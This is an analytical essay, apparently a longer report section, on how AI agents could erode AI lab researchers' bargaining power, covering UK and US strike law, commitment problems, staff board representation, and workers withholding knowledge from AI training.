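The employees who spoke to Steinhorn said Google DeepMind's legal position is that staff can negotiate only over holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts the company takes or which technologies they work on. The staff want an agreement that lets them refuse certain projects for ethical reasons. One researcher told Nolan that they might regain leverage through a place in the company's ethics or deployment reviews, or even on Alphabet's board.

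The company's view is close to what the law can require of it. When the Central Arbitration Committee orders an employer to recognize a union, the employer has to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. The unions' petition asks for recognition on exactly those subjects. Google is free to discuss military contracts as well, but the committee would not normally require it to.

Recognition could still help staff indirectly. Suppose a union is prepared to strike for a raise that would cost Google $30 million a year. The union could offer to drop that demand in exchange for the ethics body, which would cost, say, $10 million a year, and both sides might prefer that to a strike. This works only if the staff could have won the raise, which again depends on how hard they are to replace.

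A British union can call a strike without being recognized by the employer, but the strike has legal protection only if the dispute is mainly about employment matters, such as working conditions or the allocation of work. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a union threatened to block the broadcast of a soccer final to South Africa in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled against the union because the dispute was political. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the union could have had a valid dispute if it had demanded a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts.

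By that reasoning, DeepMind staff would be safer striking for the right to refuse military work than striking to make Google cancel its military contracts. But that right becomes less valuable as agents improve, because Google could grant it and keep the contracts if agents can do the work that people decline.

### Limits on bargaining in the United States

OpenAI, Anthropic and much of Google DeepMind's workforce are in the United States, where the National Labor Relations Act governs most private employers. Unions are rare in the industry. Steinhorn cites official figures showing that 3.7 percent of people in computer and mathematical occupations belong to one.

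US employers must bargain over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". A decision to sell models to the Pentagon probably isn't covered, and a union that insisted on bargaining over it to the point of deadlock would be breaking the law. A rule about how many hours safety testers get before a release might be covered, since it affects their working conditions, but the argument would be weak.

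A union might find it easier to make an employer bargain over replacing staff with agents than over a military contract. In *Fibreboard v. NLRB* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a company had to bargain before giving its maintenance workers' jobs to a contractor who would do the same work in the same plant. A union could argue that replacing staff with agents is like hiring that contractor. The employer would answer that changing how it does research is a business decision. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Court ruled that a company need not bargain over closing part of its business for economic reasons, though it must bargain over the effects on its workers.

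The Act also excludes supervisors, so an employer need not bargain with them and may dismiss them for joining a strike. A supervisor is someone with real authority to hire, fire, discipline or direct other employees using independent judgment. Leading a project is not enough by itself. Since AI agents are not employees, a researcher who directs only agents would presumably not be a supervisor.

But the Supreme Court has also excluded "managerial" employees, who help set and carry out company policy. If agents take over running experiments and leave people to choose research directions, labs will have a stronger argument that their senior researchers are managerial. The researchers who are hardest to replace could then have the least legal protection if they went on strike.

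### Permanent replacement

The main legal risk for US strikers comes from *NLRB v. Mackay Radio & Telegraph Co.*, a 1938 Supreme Court decision. Telegraph operators in San Francisco had gone on strike, and the company brought in operators from other offices. When the strike collapsed, some replacements wanted to stay, and the company refused to take back several strikers who had been active in the union. The Court found that the company had illegally singled them out, but it also said that an employer need not dismiss the people it hired during a strike to make room for returning strikers.

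An employer can permanently replace economic strikers, who strike over matters such as pay. The strikers are not formally fired, and they have a right to be considered first when a suitable post becomes vacant, but they may wait a long time without a job.

The risk of permanent replacement removes much of what makes striking safer than quitting for lab researchers. A striker who is permanently replaced may lose their unvested shares or work visa, just as if they had quit. The threat of replacement is weak at present because few qualified people are available to hire, but AI agents could strengthen it. If a lab permanently assigns a striker's work to agents, there may never be a vacancy for that person to return to.

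Strikers have more protection if they are protesting an unfair labor practice, which is an employer's violation of the Act. For example, if a lab fired people for organizing a union and their colleagues went on strike over it, the lab would have to give the strikers their jobs back when they offered to return, even if it had hired replacements. The lab could still use agents during the strike, so the exception protects the strikers' jobs better than their bargaining power.

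Britain has no equivalent of the *Mackay* rule. Firing someone for taking part in a properly organized strike generally counts as unfair dismissal, so DeepMind staff in London risk less by striking than researchers in California would.

### Bans on replacements and software

A ban on replacement workers would protect a lab's strikers only if it also covered AI agents. Existing bans refer to people. Quebec's labor code limits an employer's use of a "person" to do strikers' work, and Canada's federal ban, in force since June 2025, covers groups such as new hires and contractors. British rules stop employment agencies from supplying temporary staff to replace strikers, but employers can still hire replacements directly.

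Whether a ban of this kind could cover software is unsettled. A lab would say that agents are equipment, and that employers have always been free to run their machines during a strike. A union would answer that the ban is meant to stop an employer from getting strikers' work done by other means. The union's case might be stronger if the lab bought the work from another company, since that looks more like hiring a contractor.

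In the bargaining example, a ban on replacing strikers that covered only people would leave the staff with 25, because the lab would use agents instead. A ban that also covered agents would return the lab's payoff in a stoppage to zero and the staff's settlement to 55. This broader ban would be hard to enforce because labs use agents throughout their ordinary work. An inspector would have to decide which of thousands of running agents were doing a striker's job and which were doing the same work as before the strike.

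## How staff and labs act when leverage is expected to fall

AI agents can weaken researchers' bargaining position before the agents are good enough to replace anyone. If managers expect to need far fewer researchers in a year, they can refuse a demand now, put up with the damage and expect never to face it again. Researchers who also expect this have reason to bargain early and to ask for things the lab can't take back.

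### Waiting for leverage to run out

Suppose a strike costs a lab 50 a month, and agents will be able to do the strikers' work in six months. The strike can then cost the lab at most 6 × 50 = 300. The staff want a safety policy that would cost the lab 10 a month for five years, or 600 in total, so the lab refuses. If the staff had more than a year of leverage left, they could threaten a strike costing more than 600, and the lab would do better to agree. This example ignores discounting, so later costs count as much as earlier ones.

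Each month of delay reduces the total cost that staff can threaten to impose by 50, so the lab gains by negotiating slowly. Legal procedure can also reduce leverage through delay. The failed union application at Apple's Cambridge store took 13 months, more than twice as long as leverage lasts in this example. The total of 300 is a high estimate, because strikers would have to go six months without pay to impose it. If the monthly cost also fell by 10 each month as agents improved, the total would be only 150.

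Nobody knows when agents will be good enough to replace the staff, and this uncertainty can help the staff. Suppose the lab thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it will still need these people in six months and have to concede then anyway. Holding out costs a certain 300 plus a 60 percent chance of another 600, or 660 on average. Conceding now costs 600, so the lab concedes. If it put the chance below 50 percent, it would hold out. Managers who expect automation soon will therefore bargain harder than managers who doubt it, whether or not they are right.

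### Promises a lab can break

The lab in the example refuses because it assumes it would have to keep its promise for five years. If nothing forced it to, it could follow the policy for six months and drop it once agents could replace the staff, at a cost of 60 to avoid losing 300. So a lab may readily make a promise that it would refuse to make binding, and staff who win a promise easily have some reason to be suspicious.

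Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's article *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) models this commitment problem in a country where an elite rules and the poor can occasionally threaten a revolution. The elite could promise to redistribute wealth, but the poor know it can stop once the danger has passed, so they may revolt anyway. Giving the poor the vote solves the problem because they keep some control over taxes even after they lose the ability to revolt.

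A group that could always threaten revolution would need the vote less, because the elite would have to keep its promises. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, with its well-organized socialist movement, got a welfare state before full democracy.

Lab researchers are far from poor, but their power may be temporary in the same way. If so, they should prefer a right they can still use later to a policy the lab can reverse, even if the policy looks more valuable today. The lab in the example won't pay more than 300 for any binding concession, though, so the safety policy would have to cost 5 a month over the five years, or end after 30 months.

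Staff can also avoid the problem by asking for something a lab does once and can't undo, such as publishing its safety research or paying into a fund it doesn't control. West Coast dockworkers made a similar deal in 1960, when they let in labor-saving machinery and employers agreed in return to pay about $29 million over five and a half years toward early retirement and guaranteed earnings.

### What Google promised DeepMind

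DeepMind's founders were probably in their strongest position just before they sold the company to Google in 2014, when they could still sell to Facebook instead. At that point they won promises from Google on military use and an ethics board. The board met only once. According to Lovely, its members included Google cofounder Larry Page and Toby Ord, a scholar of existential risk.

After the sale, the founders could no longer take Facebook's offer, and Google, which had made the promises, owned DeepMind. This fits the commitment problem well, because Google had a strong reason to agree to an ethics board while it was trying to buy DeepMind and much less reason to convene one afterward.

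What happened to the military promise fits this pattern less well. In 2018 DeepMind and its founders signed an open letter affirming that no machine should decide to take a human life. In April 2024 Time magazine reported that Google was providing cloud computing to Israel's military, and in early 2025 Google dropped its broader ban on harmful uses. But DeepMind's researchers had not become easy to replace by then, and if anything they were scarcer than in 2014.

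But the founders' position had changed. Co-founder Demis Hassabis was one of the two executives who announced the 2025 policy. When Time asked whether he had compromised so that he could continue his research, he said no and cited geopolitical uncertainty. The person best placed to hold Google to its promise no longer wanted to, so a lasting right needs someone who is both able to enforce it and still willing to.

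Companies keep some voluntary promises. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without guarantees against domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The Trump administration responded by labeling the company a supply chain risk. Lovely treats this as a rare exception. Anthropic's executives wanted the restrictions themselves, so the case is little evidence of what staff could enforce if the executives changed their minds.

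### Rights that could outlast leverage

In the United States, a union can enforce a collective agreement, which is its contract with an employer, through arbitration and the federal courts. A national union can pay for the case, so enforcement doesn't depend on whether the lab's remaining researchers could stop any work. But collective agreements usually last only a few years. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on studios' use of AI after a 148-day strike in 2023, in a contract that ran only until May 2026. When an agreement ends, staff have to negotiate the next one with whatever leverage they have left. If automation reduced the group covered by the agreement to one person, US law would no longer require the employer to bargain.

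British law presumes that a collective agreement is not legally binding unless it is in writing and states that it is. Its terms can still bind an employer if they become part of each employee's contract. That works for pay or working hours, but it is harder to see how an individual could use their contract to enforce a ban on military sales.

An individual right to refuse work, which the DeepMind union drive also seeks, is easier to write into an employment contract, and even the last researcher at a lab could enforce it in court. British law already gives medical staff a right to refuse to take part in abortions, but in *Greater Glasgow Health Board v Doogan* (2014) the Supreme Court held that this right covered only hands-on participation and did not entitle two midwives to refuse to supervise colleagues who took part. By that reasoning, researchers could refuse to do military work themselves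 but might still have to supervise AI agents that did it.

Even a broader right would not stop a project that agents could complete alone. If a human researcher had to approve the project, the lab could look for one who was willing.

A director elected by staff would have a say over a lab's projects. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist, suggests that AI talent could press for a board representative or for works councils, which are formal bodies that advise executives. The venture capitalist expects the talent's power to keep growing with the technology, but attributes that power to supply and demand, citing a technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people know how to make a state-of-the-art model. Agents that could do the same work would add to the supply.

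A staff-elected director would still have a vote after strikes had stopped hurting the lab. But the other directors could outvote them every time, and directors owe their duties to the company, not to the people who elected them. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared German companies that had to give staff a third of board seats with slightly younger companies that did not, and found no clear effect on wages.

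German law also ties staff board seats to the number of employees. Staff get a third of the seats if a company has more than 500 employees and half if it has more than 2,000, so a lab that automated most of its work could fall below both thresholds. A works council needs only five permanent employees. A lab could guarantee a staff seat at any size by writing it into its charter, but if it employed only a few people, managers could largely choose who voted.

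Unlike anything else on offer, Anthropic's special shares for employees, called Class E stock, make them voting shareholders. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the stock would provide tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues, and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes votes on specified protections.

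Courts in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, could enforce these votes even if the staff could no longer disrupt the company's work. Delaware law also generally gives a class of shareholders a separate vote on any charter change that would harm that class's special rights. Class E is therefore probably harder to take away than a policy or an expiring contract. If employees vote as a class, a staff of fifty might have as much say as a staff of five thousand did, although managers would have chosen which fifty people had those votes.

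It is less clear how much staff could do with these votes. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a single Class F share gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has its own special share, which lets it elect most directors. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, employees can help overrule the Trust, but only together with the founders.

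The trust's share has no expiry date, but the founders' share disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders left for 90 days. Employees might then also lose their ability to overrule the trust. Even if they kept it, a vote on limited matters would be unlikely to let them cancel a military contract or stop a training run.

The rules are also hard to check, though employees who want a right that will last years need to know who can abolish it. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) examined the charter as it stood before the planned listing and found nothing in it that let other shareholders override the trust. Any such mechanism had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

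### Automating because staff are strong

Staff who use their leverage may also encourage the lab to eliminate it. The usual starting point is the hold-up problem, which Paul Grout analyzed in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts* (1984). Suppose a company spends 100 on equipment that will bring in 160. Once it has spent the money, its staff can demand half of the 160, leaving the company with a loss of 20. A company that foresees this won't buy the equipment, so staff with leverage can discourage investment.

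But strong staff make equipment that can replace them more attractive. In the earlier bargaining example, agents that could keep 60 of the output going in a stoppage raised what the lab kept from 45 to 75 a month, even though normal output stayed at 100. The lab would therefore pay up to 30 a month for agents that it used only as a threat. More generally:

monthly value of the threat = staff's share of the surplus × output agents could produce in a stoppage

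If the staff captured none of the surplus, the lab would gain nothing from the threat and would buy agents only if they made its research better or cheaper.

In *Institutions, Holdup, and Automation* (2023), Giorgio Presidente found that countries with more labor-friendly institutions invested more in industrial robots. The relationship was stronger in industries with high sunk costs, meaning money a company can't recover once it's spent. Such companies are the most exposed to hold-up, where workers take a share of the returns after the company has invested, so Presidente concludes that some automate partly to prevent it.

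Countries with strong labor institutions differ from others in many ways, and the comparison between industries only partly accounts for those differences. In the German board study, companies with staff on their boards invested more than the others, whereas the simple hold-up theory predicts they would invest less. That extra investment might include automation, but wages were no higher, so these companies had no extra wage costs to avoid by automating.

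Workers can keep their power even when employers automate in response to strikes. In the 1820s, mill owners around Manchester were tired of strikes by skilled cotton spinners and asked the engineer Richard Roberts for a machine that could do the spinners' work without them. He patented his self-acting mule in 1825, but spinners kept a strong union for decades because the mills still needed people to mind the machines and manage the assistants.

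Frontier labs have large sunk costs, and during a strike they would still have to pay for compute they had already committed to. But fear of losing to rivals already gives a company like Anthropic enough reason to automate research, whatever its staff demand. Researchers who kept quiet to avoid provoking their employer would therefore probably delay automation very little. Staff demands might have more effect on which jobs a lab automated first, since managers could start with the group that caused them the most trouble.

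### Withholding knowledge from the agents

An AI lab can train agents on records of how its own researchers work, whereas factories buy robots from outside suppliers. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) models how workers respond when they realize their employer can use their work this way. In the model, a firm bargains with its workers in two periods and can't commit in the first to what it will pay in the second. The more knowledge workers reveal in the first period, the better the AI the firm can train, and the more it can produce in the second if a post stays empty.

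Workers who expect AI trained on their data to weaken their bargaining position hold some knowledge back. That reduces output immediately and makes the AI worse. Under some conditions, even the firm ends up worse off than it would have been without AI, because workers don't believe its promises about how it will use their data. Everyone could then gain if the firm made a credible commitment not to train on that data.

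The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarizes an experiment from the March 2026 version of the paper. The 971 participants regularly took paid online surveys. Half watched a video explaining that companies can train AI on records of people's work, including the participants' own survey answers. The other half watched a similar video that left this out. The researchers then offered participants $10 for the right to use their past survey data. Forty-one percent of the informed group refused, compared with 25 percent of the others.

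The result is more convincing than a statement of intent because participants gave up real money. But survey answers are very different from research expertise, and most of the informed group still sold their data. In the 2025 draft, which covered knowledge from people's regular jobs, the effect looked smaller. Among workers with useful information in private messages or personal AI prompt histories, those who had seen the video were about 6 percent less willing to share any of it.

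Lab researchers would find some knowledge hard to withhold. Their code and instructions to agents are normally on company systems, and a researcher who avoided using agents would get less done. Researchers could more easily keep quiet about why a promising idea failed or which result they distrusted. That might protect their jobs, but it could also leave colleagues unaware of a safety problem.

A researcher gains little by withholding knowledge that colleagues also have. Suppose either of two researchers could supply the records needed to train an agent. If one refuses, the lab uses the other's, so neither can charge much. About 70 percent of the informed workers in the 2025 survey nonetheless favored an individual right to sell their data. Cullen and colleagues show that such a right can leave workers worse off than if AI did not exist, because each sale weakens everyone else's position.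 If the workers owned the data collectively, they could withhold all of it and bargain for a share of the gains.

The model leaves out disagreements inside the group. It also assumes that a firm can't get equivalent data elsewhere, but a lab might hire contractors to record themselves doing similar tasks, or let agents learn by trial and error. Withholding would work best for knowledge that few people have and that a computer can't easily discover by testing.

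In April 2026 Meta, which also trains AI models, announced a tool that would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks so that AI agents could learn how people use computers. Staff objected, and more than 1,500 people signed a petition against it. In early June, Meta told staff they could pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). In *'We have heard your concerns'*, Hale (2026) thought it unlikely that Meta would grant every request.

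Later that month Meta paused the whole program. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reports that it did so after letting the whole company see sensitive data. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) mentions both the protests and the leak. The petition probably won the half-hour breaks, while the leak seems to have been the more immediate cause of the pause. The signatories were also protecting ordinary computer skills, which Meta could record elsewhere, so their leverage over the data was weak. Because Meta only paused the program, it could start logging again once it had fixed the leak.
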